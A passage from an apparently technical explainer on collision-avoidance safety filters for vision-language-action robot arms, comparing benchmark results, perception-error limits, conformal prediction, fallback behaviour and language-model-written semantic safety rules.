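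The WBAG filter, which protects the whole arm and the held object from every other object in the scene, reached 97.38% safety. Safety fell to 77.50% when the filter left out the held object, and to 68.40% when it protected only the gripper and held object. The simulator identified the task objects for every filter in this test, so the 97.38% doesn't account for any mistakes a robot would make in identifying them itself.

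These filters miss more than the 1 in 100 harmful movements assumed in the earlier illustration of a separate layer's value. About 32% of collisions remained when Agarwal's shield was switched on, 11% with VLPSA and 3% with WBAG. The three tests counted collisions differently, so the ranking is only approximate.

### When the obstacle moves

Agarwal also built a version of the benchmark with moving hazards. It has six conditions: the hazard stays still, circles, shuttles over 30 cm, or moves 5, 15 or 30 cm away and stops. The shield cut the average collision rate across all six from 65.62% to 27.27%. The average safe-success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot completes its task without a collision, rose from 29.35% to 50.43%.

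AEGIS never updates the obstacle's position, but it did better here than one might expect. It collided in 35.74% of episodes, and its safe-success rate of 44.90% wasn't significantly lower than the shield's. The conditions probably helped, because in three of the six the hazard stays within about 5 cm of where it started, so the old ellipsoid still covers much of the right area.

Park and colleagues set a harder test for KNOWS, their filter that re-locates every object at each step. Their Level III obstacles move adversarially for 1.5 seconds and then stop. For comparison, they used a simplified AEGIS-like filter that gets the obstacle's exact starting position from the simulator and never updates it. These are averages over the four groups of tasks:

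| | Collisions, still obstacles | Collisions, moving obstacles | Safe success, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82% | 76% | 21% |
| Fixed obstacle position | 21% | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 27% | 56% |

The fixed filter barely helped when the obstacle moved. In the group of tasks that vary the robot's goal, the robot collided in 90.5% of episodes with the fixed filter and 90.0% with no filter. KNOWS did somewhat worse than the fixed filter when obstacles stayed still, partly because it had to find them with cameras while the fixed filter got exact data.

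### Where the protection is lost

*VLSA* attributes AEGIS's remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, such as naming the wrong object, locating it badly, or trimming away part of its shape. Agarwal's results suggest that perception errors are only part of the problem. In the condition where the hazard moves 30 cm away, Agarwal replaced the shield's estimates with exact data from the simulator, one piece at a time.

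| What the shield used | Collisions |
|---|---|
| No shield | 45.99% |
| Hazard's position frozen at the start | 30.29% |
| Shape from cameras, motion from optical flow (the full system) | 22.44% |
| Shape from cameras, true motion | 20.19% |
| Exact shape, true motion | 18.43% |

With perfect information about the hazard's location, the shield cut the collision rate by 27.56 percentage points. With ordinary cameras, it cut the rate by 23.55 points, about 85% as much. Better perception alone would leave most of the remaining collisions, because 18.43% of episodes still count as collisions even with perfect information.

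Agarwal doesn't break down that 18.43% by cause, but the design leaves the elbow, upper arm and held object unprotected and has no fallback, and these gaps probably contribute. WBAG's results also suggest that incomplete coverage is a large part of the cause, although its test used stationary obstacles and a looser threshold.

The shield tolerates moderate errors in position. When Agarwal shifted the ellipsoid 2.5 cm away from a still hazard, the shield kept 92% of its benefit, and at 5 cm it kept 73%. The cameras' typical error was about 2.1 cm. Updating more than four times per second made little difference, while updating once every two seconds or less often lost most of the benefit of tracking.

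Running the object detector again at regular intervals was no better than freezing the first estimate, with collisions in 30.13% of episodes. The system accepted a new detection only if it was within 5 cm of the last position, to avoid switching to a different object. But a fast-moving hazard could move more than 5 cm between detections, and the system then rejected correct detections.

Average collision rates can also fail to reveal naming errors. The rate was 22.44% whether the hazard's name came from a vision-language model or a corrected caption. But in six of the 624 episodes, the model produced the same plausible but wrong phrase, and the shield protected a different object.

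### Is a 1 mm nudge a collision?

SafeLIBERO's criterion treats a carton that shifts by 2 mm the same as one that falls off the table. It also records a disturbance even when the robot didn't touch the obstacle, for instance if the robot pushed a bowl into it. Agarwal therefore also counted only the episodes in which the simulator recorded contact between the robot and the hazard. All the rates fell, while the ranking stayed the same:

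| Average over the six conditions | Moved more than 1 mm | Recorded contact |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65.62% | 53.85% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 23.61% |
| Agarwal's shield | 27.27% | 13.17% |

The shield removes 58% of collisions by the 1 mm criterion and 76% by the contact criterion. The 1 mm criterion understates the benefit because the shield is better at preventing direct hits than slight disturbances. The collisions that remain are also milder. With still hazards, the typical collision moved the object 14.8 cm without a filter and 3.3 cm when the shield protected the gripper, wrist and forearm.

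The simulator's physics engine, MuJoCo, detects contact using simplified shapes that can extend beyond the visible object, so it can register contact between objects that look separate. Wilkinson and colleagues found that 89% of the unfiltered model's collisions involved real overlap between the visible shapes, but only 41% of VLPSA's did. They excluded most of the doubtful cases from their results. When they applied the original 1 mm criterion instead, every statistically clear difference between the methods remained.

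The right threshold depends on the object. Moving a milk carton by 5 mm does no harm, so the 10 mm limit that Zhen and colleagues use is more sensible for tableware than a 5 mm limit. Neither distance is a good measure of harm to a hand, because a contact that barely moves a hand can still pinch or cut it.

### Safe but unfinished

Overall success rates hide most of what a filter costs. Agarwal's unfiltered robot completed 60.00% of the still-hazard tasks and the shielded one 60.31%, which looks like no cost at all. The cost becomes visible when the published rates are split into four outcomes. (The table uses the version of Agarwal's shield that keeps the hazard's position fixed, since nothing moved.)

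| Test | Filter | Finished, no collision | Unfinished, no collision | Finished, collision | Unfinished, collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | None | 15.1% | 1.5% | 44.9% | 38.5% |
| Agarwal | AEGIS | 49.8% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Agarwal | Multi-link shield | 52.9% | 21.9% | 8.7% | 16.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | None | 18.3% | 4.8% | 30.8% | 46.1% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | AEGIS | 54.4% | 18.6% | 13.7% | 13.3% |
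| Wilkinson and colleagues | VLPSA | 52.1% | 39.1% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| Zhen and colleagues | None | 19.0% | 2.3% | 39.6% | 39.2% |
| Zhen and colleagues | AEGIS | 51.1% | 19.8% | 11.3% | 17.9% |
| Zhen and colleagues | WBAG | 59.4% | 38.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% |

Agarwal calls the episodes in the second outcome column safe failures. With the shield, they rose from 1.50% to 21.94% of episodes. The first figure is low mainly because the unfiltered robot avoided a collision in only about 17% of episodes. The shield reduced collisions by 58 percentage points, while safe completions rose by about 38 points and safe failures by about 20.

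The three teams report similar safe-failure rates for AEGIS, between 18.6% and 19.8%. VLPSA and WBAG prevent far more collisions than AEGIS, but their safe-failure rates are about twice as high. VLPSA's safe-success rate is no better than AEGIS's, and WBAG's is about 8 percentage points higher.

A safe failure is nearly always better than a collision. But a robot that leaves four tasks in ten unfinished isn't much use, and its owner may be tempted to loosen the filter or turn it off.

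A filter that avoids more objects can interfere more with the task. Zhen and colleagues took an AEGIS-like filter that avoided one obstacle and made it avoid every object outside the task. The share of safe episodes rose from 72.94% to 82.75%, but the safe-success rate fell from 55.56% to 46.25%. In the tasks that vary which object the robot must move, VLPSA lowered overall success from 49.5% without a filter to 39.0%, although it raised safe success from 20.8% to 38.2%.

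A filter that rarely has to intervene lowers task success much less. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that looks ahead using an exact simulator, on eight combinations of model and benchmark. The share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. The largest change in task success was a drop from 88.0% to 83.0%, and the others were all within three points. A real robot has no exact simulator of its surroundings, so these results are closer to a best case than to a forecast of how the filter would perform on one.

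A filter also does not make a weak model capable. *CarryOn* (2026) tested its own shield on LIBERO-Safety with OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA. Compared with an adapted AEGIS, the shield reduced violations from 42.0% to 17.2%, but the share of episodes in which the robot completed its task without a violation rose only from 12.3% to 14.8%.

### Why a correction confuses the model

A filter can itself cause distribution shift. When it pushes the gripper up and over a carton, for example, the camera views and joint positions may be unlike any in the model's demonstrations.

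Action chunks add a second problem. In Agarwal's simulations, π0.5 generates ten actions from one set of images, enough for half a second. Each action is a movement relative to the current position, and the model generates the later ones as if the earlier ones will be carried out. If the third action would move the gripper 1 cm to the left and the shield cancels it, the gripper ends the chunk 1 cm too far to the right, provided nothing else changes. The model gets no information about the error until the next images arrive. The shield corrected about a quarter of all actions, so such mismatches were common.

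Even then, the new images show only where the arm is, not that a filter blocked a movement. The model may therefore keep proposing the same movement, and the filter may keep blocking it, until time runs out. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a related failure, in which VLPSA pushes the model off its path and the model tries to pick up an object that the filter won't let it touch. They also saw failures when the robot was holding something and needed a longer detour than the model could plan.

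*Intervention-Robust VLA* shows that a filter on a real arm can prevent collisions but sharply reduce task success. An obstacle stood directly in the way of two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer. Without a filter, π0.5 hit the obstacle in all 20 trials of each task, but still completed the sponge task in 30% of trials and the drawer task in 45%. A filter based on AEGIS prevented every collision but cut success to 5% on each task, or one trial in 20.

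How much the filter reduces task success depends on the model. With the same filter, the success rate of GR00T N1.5, another VLA model, rose from 35% to 40% on the sponge task and fell from 70% to 40% on the drawer task. With only 20 trials each, the small rise could easily be chance, but the larger drop is less likely to be.

### Braking without leaving the path

One remedy, which Römer and colleagues proposed in November 2025, is a path-consistent filter that changes only the robot's speed. In the real-arm tests, they gave the model camera images and joint angles but no speed data, so that slowing down would not itself produce unfamiliar inputs.

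In the simulated tests described earlier, the robot succeeded 91% of the time with no filter and 69% with this one. With the same trajectory software running but the braking turned off, it succeeded 70% of the time, so most of the drop came from converting the model's commands into joint movements rather than from braking. When the filter allowed gentle contact, success was 72%.

Planning over the whole chunk of actions also improved success. When the filter planned a separate path for each action, the success rate was only 44%, because the robot tended to stop at every step.

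The real-arm results are more persuasive. In one task, the robot put red blocks into a box while a person reached in to take the green ones. It succeeded in 80% of 30 trials with the braking filter, 77% with no filter and 43% with a barrier filter. When the barrier filter pushed the arm away from the person's hand, the model often struggled to recover. Across four combinations of task and model, success averaged 79% without the braking filter and 80% with it. Only one of the four used a VLA model, the small SmolVLA. It took blocks from a person's hand, succeeding 77% of the time without the braking filter and 80% with it.

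Without the filter, the robot broke the safety rules in every trial, on average 56% of the time. With the filter, it didn't break them in any trial. A violation means that the arm was moving, or moving with too much energy, in a place the person could have reached, whether or not it hit anyone. The filter enforces the same rules that the researchers used for scoring, so the lack of violations shows that it worked as designed. This is weaker evidence about injuries, which also depend on whether the assumed limits on human movement are right.

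Braking works when the obstacle moves away by itself, as a hand usually does. A milk carton stays where it is, so on SafeLIBERO's Level II scenes a robot that could only brake would often stop in front of it until the episode ended. Römer and colleagues designed the filter for moving obstacles and left stationary ones to future work.

For stationary obstacles, better demonstrations seem more promising. *Intervention-Robust VLA* replaced repeated direct demonstrations with ones that curved or swung to either side, without any obstacle present, and kept the total at 200 per task. With the AEGIS-style filter on, π0.5 then completed the sponge task safely in 65% of trials and the drawer task in 75%, compared with 5% before. When the demonstrators steered around real obstacles instead, the rates were 75% and 90%.

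The model still needed the filter after this training. Without it, the model trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of sponge trials with familiar obstacles and only 50% with unfamiliar ones. The filter kept the arm from hitting anything, and the demonstrations let the model continue the task after the filter intervened.

### People, force and time

Few of these results come from real machines, and the samples are small. Agarwal tested the multi-link shield on an SO-101, a small desktop arm, while a person carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 episodes without the shield and in 3 of 16 with it. If the shield had no effect, a gap that large would occur only about 1% of the time. The size of the benefit is less certain, because 3 out of 16 is compatible with a true contact rate from 4% to 46%. The arm completed 13 tasks without the shield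 and 11 with it, a difference too small to show whether the shield hurt performance.

The main test in *Intervention-Robust VLA* included 240 filtered trials across two models, two tasks and three kinds of training data, and none ended in a collision. Pooled, these trials suggest a collision rate below about 1.3% in those conditions. That is much better than AEGIS does in simulation, probably in part because each trial had only one obstacle, always of a familiar type.

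Wilkinson and colleagues ran VLPSA on a larger arm while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The arm twice put a banana in a bowl without hitting anything. They present this as a demonstration and give no collision rate. *VLSA* likewise shows its real-arm comparison in a video.

Most of the simulations don't include people. LIBERO-Safety has scenes with a simulated hand, but Cui and colleagues caution that their benchmark can't fully capture unpredictable human behaviour, real contact or hardware delays. A real person may, for example, reach past the arm or grab the object it is holding.

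The main benchmarks also don't measure force. A gripper that stops against a hand and one that crushes it can produce the same entry in a table of contacts. Römer and colleagues are an exception, because their filter limits the arm's kinetic energy in tasks where contact is allowed. The limit is 0.265 joules for a free hand, 0.014 joules for a hand that the arm could trap against something, and 0.001 joules when the robot feeds a person with a fork, to protect the eyes. For an arm with an effective moving mass of 3 kg, those limits correspond to speeds of about 42, 10 and 2.6 cm per second. Their counted feeding trials used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and they tried the task with a real person only as a demonstration.

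Even if every SafeLIBERO episode ran to its time limit, all 1,600 would total about eight hours of operation, compared with 30,000 hours in the earlier testing example. The simulator also resets the scene after each episode, so the benchmark can't measure the effects of a camera slowly slipping out of alignment or of brakes wearing.

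## When does the proof stop applying to the real machine?

The proof stops applying when any one of its conditions is false, and several usually are on a robot that runs a VLA model. For example, the camera-based estimate of the glass's position may be slightly off, the glass may move before the next update, or the filter may find no permitted action. Researchers have fixes for most of these failures, but each fix replaces a strong assumption with a weaker one that someone still has to justify, such as a limit on the error in the position estimate. Nobody can yet justify that limit with certainty for a neural detector in a new room.

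### When the camera is wrong

An ordinary barrier filter treats the estimated position of the glass as its true position. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. Its method needs a value for $\epsilon$, the largest error the estimate can contain, and tightens the barrier condition to cover every position within $\epsilon$ of the estimate.

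For a gripper moving straight toward the glass, the tightened condition is again a speed limit:

$$v \le \alpha(\hat{h} - \epsilon)$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the estimated clearance. With $\alpha = 5$ per second, an estimated clearance of 10 cm and an error of up to 3 cm, the speed limit drops from 0.5 to 0.35 m/s. The gripper can never bring the estimated clearance below 3 cm, so the true clearance can't become negative.

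If the gripper can move in any direction, the method also subtracts a term that grows with the size of the command, because an error in position makes the direction to the glass uncertain. When the error is as large as the distance to the glass, the glass could be on either side, and no movement is certain to increase the clearance. A barrier that works with perfect sensors may therefore have no valid measurement-robust version.

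When a valid version exists, the theorem is as strong as the original. The machine stays in the same safe set as long as the error never exceeds $\epsilon$.

Dean and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning research seldom supplies such a limit, because it mostly studies average errors. They assume instead that a detector's error at any position shrinks as the number of nearby training examples grows. This assumption suited their test, in which a fixed virtual camera watched a simulated Segway and the training set had 800 images spread evenly over its positions and tilt angles. Even so, the largest error in the run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the filter allowed for. The Segway still stayed safe, while an ordinary barrier filter let it leave the safe set.

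Filters for VLA models have much less information to rely on. Agarwal's median error for still hazards was 2.1 cm, so half the errors were larger. For moving hazards, the typical error was about 5 cm. These figures describe the camera system well, but neither is an upper limit on the error that could be used in the theorem.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) shows that larger errors in the estimated position also force a choice between two kinds of filter. Filters that tighten the safety condition at the estimated position tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Filters that accept only actions that are safe for every possible position make a robot hesitate in front of an obstacle, because steering left is unsafe for some of those positions and steering right is unsafe for others.

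Rober and colleagues propose a compromise, the DMR-CBF. It assumes the worst case for how the clearance changes without any command, but calculates the effect of the command from the estimated position alone. Once it has chosen an action, a quick extra calculation can confirm that the action is safe for every possible position. They also trained a neural network to imitate and then improve on this filter (the NMR-CBF), which gives up the proof. These are the results of 1,000 simulated drone flights per filter with fairly large errors:

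| Filter | Collisions | Ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Adaptive tightening at the estimated position | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Safe for every possible position | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF (learned) | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

They then tried the learned filter on a four-legged robot that underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 cm. When using an ordinary barrier, the robot collided in three of ten runs, compared with none of ten when using the learned filter. That is too few runs to establish a difference without the simulations. The researchers had set the filter's error limit to cover errors that they had measured or added themselves, and that information isn't available for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

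### A probability instead of a limit

Conformal prediction gives up the hard limit and offers a probability. Engineers collect $N$ scenes in which they know where everything is, and record the detector's worst error $U$ in each. They sort these errors and take the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ as the threshold $q$. For a new scene,

$$P(U_{\text{new}} \le q) \ge 1-\delta$$

With 400 scenes and a target of 85%, the threshold is the 341st smallest error. The reasoning does not depend on the network's internals. If the new scene comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability.

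Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, applied the method to a robot that walks through rooms full of chairs. For each calibration room, they calculated how much to enlarge the detector's boxes to enclose every chair from every sampled viewpoint. To guarantee safety in 85% of new rooms, they had to add 73 cm to each side of every box. They used a slightly stricter threshold than the formula above so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. The robot could still get through because the software treated only the space where boxes from successive viewpoints overlapped as occupied. In 30 real layouts, the robot avoided collisions 90% of the time. This is consistent with the 85% guarantee, although 30 trials are compatible with any rate from about 73% to 98%.

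Checking every viewpoint takes a lot of work, but it solves a problem that affects all safety filters. A filter changes where the robot goes and therefore what the camera sees, so images recorded without the filter no longer represent what the detector will receive. *Intervention-Robust VLA* describes the same effect on the model that proposes the actions. When Dixit and colleagues calibrated on the average viewpoint instead of the worst one, the method added only 2 cm to the boxes. The robot then mistook occupied space for free space in every real trial and hit a chair in half of them.

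Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, ran into this problem with a simulated aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Their detector returns a set of possible positions, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe for all of them. But their calibration images didn't come from the shielded aircraft. They suggest alternating between building the shield and collecting new images with it in place, but leave proving that this works to future research.

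The strength of a guarantee also depends on whether its probability applies to a single action or a whole run. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if each permitted action carries a risk of at most $\lambda$, the risk over $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$, even with perfect perception. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the strictest setting they tried, the upper limit on the risk over 30 steps is 96%, which is almost no guarantee. Dixit and colleagues' 85% doesn't weaken with each step in this way because it applies to a whole run in one room.

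Neither figure is close to what a household robot needs. A guarantee for 99.9% of rooms requires at least 999 calibration rooms, since with fewer the formula returns an infinite threshold. A 73 cm margin would also put most of a kitchen counter off limits. Cameras close to the counter should need a much smaller margin, but confirming that would require calibrating with them. Dixit and colleagues' method also assumes that nothing in the room moves.

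So for a neural detector in a new scene, the number comes from whoever chose the calibration scenes, and it is only as good as their claim that the new scene resembles those scenes. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, describes robust versions that tolerate some difference, for example between a simulator and reality. These versions need a limit on the size of the difference, and someone has to supply that limit too. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) suggests switching to a more conservative filter whenever the robot's inferences are poor. This is sensible, but it relies on a score that can identify poor inferences.

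Conformal prediction still seems the better choice for neural detectors today, because its assumption can at least be tested, while a worst-case limit for a neural network is usually a guess. A company can test the assumption by visiting 100 new homes and counting how often the detector's error exceeds the threshold.

### From the command to the arm

A real filter holds each command for perhaps 50 milliseconds. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that a discrete-time proof covers only the moments when the command changes.

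Suppose the forbidden zone around a glass is a circle with a radius of 5 cm, and the gripper passes it at 1 m/s. With a check every 50 milliseconds, the gripper can be on the circle at two checks in a row and 7 mm inside it in between. At 0.2 m/s, the top speed in the SafeLIBERO simulations, it would go only a quarter of a millimetre inside.

There are good fixes for this gap. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a fixed margin to the condition at each check, large enough to cover anything that can happen before the next check, and proves that the machine is then safe at all times. Delays between command and movement need more care. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) defines the safe states using a backup controller that also updates only at fixed intervals, so the proof applies to the controller the machine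 actually runs. For slow arms, I/O timing is a small problem compared with perception.

The arm may also not move as the filter commands. Park and colleagues' filter, KNOWS, chooses a movement for the gripper, and another controller works out how to move the joints. The guarantee holds for the real arm only to within that controller's tracking error, which they did not calculate, relying instead on collision tests. If someone showed that the gripper always stays within 5 mm of its commanded path, engineers could restore this part of the proof by adding 5 mm to the margin, but the proof would still not cover the elbow.

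### How far can a hand move before the next update?

In Agarwal's simulations, a hazard drifts only 12.5 mm in the 250 milliseconds between tracker updates, and a slightly larger ellipsoid would cover that. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 40 cm in the same time. Enlarging the ellipsoid by 40 cm would leave the arm almost nowhere to work.

More frequent updates help only to a limited extent. When Agarwal moved hazards 2.5 cm from where the filter had placed them, the filter kept 82% of its benefit. At 5 cm, it kept only 28%. A hand at 1.6 m/s moves 5 cm in 31 milliseconds, which is less than one 50-millisecond control step. The model also took 177 milliseconds to produce each new chunk of actions on the laptop that ran the whole system. If the software waits for the result, the arm gets no new commands during that time, and the hand could travel 28 cm.

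The fix is to allow for everywhere the person could be by the time the arm has stopped, as Römer and colleagues' braking filter does. This requires an assumption about how fast people move.

The gripper from the earlier examples, which approaches at 0.63 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², illustrates the effect of such an assumption. If the hand may move toward it at up to 1.6 m/s and the last update is 250 milliseconds old, the two can close a distance of 1.16 m before the gripper stops. With updates every 20 milliseconds, they can close 0.65 m. Most of that 0.65 m is the distance the hand covers while the arm brakes, so slowing the arm would help more than speeding up the camera further.

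*OcclusionCBF* (2026) extends this idea to obstacles that the robot can't see, such as a person about to step out from behind a shelf. At each step, it predicts the places a hidden obstacle could occupy and certifies a backup manoeuvre that avoids them. Its theorem guarantees collision avoidance for "every obstacle motion covered by the occupancy prediction", so it doesn't apply if the prediction covers only walking speeds and a child runs out.

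Tracker updates can also violate the proof's assumptions. When Agarwal's tracker loses a hazard, it holds the last position and searches for the object. When it finds a match, the hazard's ellipsoid can jump. If it jumps 4 cm toward a gripper that was 3 cm away, the calculated clearance becomes −1 cm although the arm hasn't moved. The barrier theorem assumes that the machine starts inside the safe set, but after this jump the machine is outside it.

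### When no action is safe

The barrier theorem covers a controller that always picks a permitted action. If no action is permitted, the theorem doesn't cover what the software does next. In that case, KNOWS commands zero movement, while Agarwal's shield carries out the model's own action and logs the event.

Both filters treat obstacles as stationary within a step, so if the arm stands still, the barrier condition reduces to $0 \ge -\alpha h$, where $h$ is the calculated gap. Standing still is therefore permitted whenever every gap is zero or more. Apart from numerical failures, either filter can fail to find a permitted action only when at least one gap is already negative, which means that the arm is too close by the filter's own calculation.

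This makes Agarwal's choice hard to defend outside a research prototype. If the model is still moving the gripper toward a glass at 0.2 m/s, the gripper travels another centimetre before the next check. The emergency stop in KNOWS is better, but it isn't certified either, because the arm travels another centimetre while stopping from 0.2 m/s with the brakes described above.

With a certified fallback, the filter permits an action only if the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe afterwards. OcclusionCBF uses its backup manoeuvre this way to prove that its program always has a solution, as long as obstacles move as predicted. The fallback is part of the guarantee because it ensures that the filter always has an action it can permit. An emergency stop added without checking in advance that there will be room to stop contributes nothing to the proof.

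Some designers soften the constraint so that the program always has a solution. They add a slack variable, an amount by which the filter may break the condition in exchange for a penalty. Cui and colleagues include one in the filter that accompanies their benchmark, and Dean and colleagues describe adding one as common practice.

The price determines how much protection is left. In the version that Dean and colleagues give, the filter minimises

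$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 + p\,s^2$$

where $s$ is the size of the violation and $p$ is the price. Suppose the model keeps pushing the gripper toward the glass at 0.8 m/s, with $\alpha = 5$ and $p = 10$. The gripper then comes to rest 8 mm inside the forbidden zone, even though stopping at the boundary was possible all along. With $p = 1000$, it stops less than a tenth of a millimetre inside. A high price therefore makes a slack variable nearly harmless in ordinary use. When the constraints really do conflict, though, the filter chooses the cheapest violation, which needn't be the least dangerous one.

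Scarbro and colleagues use the term "stuck state" for a situation in which no action is permitted. They suggest that designers measure before deployment how often stuck states occur, and treat each one in operation as an early warning. In their taxiing example, requiring more certainty from the detector produced larger sets of possible positions, so the aircraft left the taxiway less often but got stuck more often. Stopping and calling a human operator is a reasonable fallback on a taxiway but a poor one in flight.

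### When the filter and the model fail together

In the earlier testing example, harm occurred once per 10,000 hours because the model proposed a harmful movement once per 100 hours and the filter independently missed 1 in 100 of them. Suppose instead that a share $\beta$ of the harmful proposals come from an error that also blinds the filter, and that it misses a fraction $m$ of the rest. The overall miss rate is

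$$\beta + (1-\beta)\,m$$

With $m = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the filter misses 10.9% of harmful proposals, and harm occurs about once per 920 hours. Making the filter perfect on the remaining proposals would reduce this only to once per 1,000 hours. Reliability engineers call the failures represented by $\beta$ common-cause failures, and beyond a certain point they matter more than the quality of the filter.

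None of the studies of VLA filters measures $\beta$, but their designs give reason to expect that it isn't small. On Agarwal's real arm, the model and the shield share a depth camera, so a smear on its lens affects both, although the model also has a wrist camera. A foundation model that names the hazard can also make systematic errors. Agarwal's naming model, for example, repeated the same wrong phrase in six episodes. A thousand robots running that software would probably all make the same mistake with the same object.

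KNOWS shares the most with the model it checks, because it reads the target from that model's attention. This is appealing because reading one attention head takes almost no extra computation, while Agarwal's separate hazard namer and detector use as much energy as nine runs of the VLA model. Vague attention is also fairly harmless, because KNOWS then avoids every object and the robot only fails its task.

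Attention that is clear but wrong is the dangerous case, because it leads the filter to exempt a hazard. Park and colleagues expect better models to produce more informative attention and therefore better filters. By the same reasoning, a weaker model, or a good one in an unfamiliar scene, gets a weaker filter when a strong one matters most.

The saving is still worthwhile if the wrapper doesn't rely too heavily on the shared signal. A robot has to touch something to be useful, and its own model is a good source for identifying that object. An independent part of the wrapper could limit the consequences of a wrong answer, for example by capping speed and force near any object that the filter has exempted. It could also block exemptions for certain things, such as anything that a separate sensor identifies as a person. Wilkinson and colleagues' laser scanners offer another form of independence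 because they don't need good lighting, although clear glass can defeat both lasers and cameras.

### How to state the scope of a guarantee

Agarwal's paper contains a paragraph headed "Guarantee scope" that other work on filters would do well to copy. It lists the theorem's assumptions and explains how the deployed system departs from them:

| The theorem assumes | The deployed shield |
|---|---|
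| Exact positions and shapes | Estimates them from colour and depth images |
| Commands that change continuously | Holds each command until the next control step |
| Arm movement that follows the modelled dynamics | Predicts the forearm's movement approximately |
| A stationary hazard | Updates a moving hazard's position at intervals |
| A permitted action at every moment | Carries out the model's action if there is none |

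Agarwal concludes that each step certifies the barrier conditions only for "the latest estimated hazard pose". Agarwal also lists the missing fixes: limits on perception error, sampled-data conditions and a term for the hazard's speed.

Park and colleagues are similarly careful, and call their barrier a practical safety margin instead of a formal certificate. They say this is because they merged two ellipsoid-separation conditions into one. The merger does little harm, because a positive gap along even one direction is enough to separate two ellipsoids. The approximate calculation at each step, the camera estimates and the joint controller are better reasons for caution.

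With the repairs in place, a scope statement for the kitchen arm might read, with illustrative numbers: "In at least 85% of kitchens like those in the calibration set, the gripper and forearm will not touch any stationary object they are supposed to avoid, provided the brakes deliver 2 m/s² and the gripper stays within 5 mm of its commanded path." The statement does not cover the elbow, objects in the gripper or anything that moves. This is a much weaker claim than "provably safe", but an engineer can test every part of it, starting with whether the brakes still deliver 2 m/s² when the arm is holding a full pan.

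## Can a filter prevent harms other than collisions?

A filter can prevent other harms, but only after a person or another model has turned them into limits the filter can enforce. Suppose a robot arm carries a full cup of water across a desk, passing 20 cm above an open laptop, and its filter keeps the cup at least 3 cm from every object. The filter leaves every action unchanged, but if the cup tips or slips, the water ruins the laptop. This is a semantic hazard because it depends on what the objects are as well as how far apart they are.

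The proof is still correct here. It shows that the arm stays in the safe set, the states where $h \ge 0$. That prevents harm only if the safe set contains no harmful states:

$$\{x : h(x) \ge 0\} \cap \mathcal{D} = \varnothing$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of states that would cause harm. If $h$ measures only distance, the filter can accept a full cup above a laptop as safe even though that state is in $\mathcal{D}$. A dry sponge in the same place gives the same $h$, so a margin wide enough to block the cup would also block the sponge.

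Handing someone a knife is harder still to filter, because a handover ends in contact and engineers have to exempt the person's hand from the distance limit. The filter then allows the robot to hand over the knife blade-first or handle-first. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives an example in which even the robot's movement is the same, tilting a kettle to pour boiling water into a mug or onto a child's hand.

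Once someone has identified the hazard, the mathematics can be easy. In a straight-sided cup of radius $r$, filled to a distance $d$ below the rim, the water reaches the rim at a tilt $\theta$ where $\tan\theta = d/r$. If $r$ is 4 cm and $d$ is 2 cm, that tilt is about 27 degrees. A barrier that keeps the tilt below 20 degrees would prevent spills, as long as the arm moves gently enough to avoid sloshing. The difficulty is the number of rules. If a household robot might carry any of 100 kinds of object past any of 100 others, someone has to judge 10,000 pairs, and the answer may differ for "above", "under" and "beside".

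### Using a language model to write the rules

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, keep the barrier filter and give the job of writing its rules to a large language model. Their system works in four steps:

1. The robot builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 depth-camera images, and a vision model labels each object.
2. The language model, GPT-4o, receives the name of the held object and of one object in the scene. For each of 12 spatial relations, such as "above" or "around", it answers whether the combination is unsafe. Further queries ask whether the arm should be cautious near the object and whether it may rotate what it is holding. The system repeats the queries about spatial relations and takes the majority answer.
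3. Software turns each unsafe relation into a forbidden region. For "above the laptop", it stretches the laptop's outline upward beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth closed shape around the result.
4. A barrier filter keeps the gripper out of every forbidden region, checking 45 times per second.

In the simplest case, the shape is an ellipsoid and the barrier is

$$h = \left(\frac{x}{a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{y}{b}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{z}{c}\right)^2 - 1$$

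where $x$, $y$ and $z$ give the gripper's position relative to the centre and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the half-widths. "Caution" changes how fast $h$ may fall. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues used $\alpha(h) = h^2$ normally and $h^2/4$ for caution. Suppose $a$ is 20 cm and the gripper is 30 cm from the centre along that axis, so that $h = 1.25$. The gripper may then approach at about 10 cm/s normally and 2.6 cm/s with caution.

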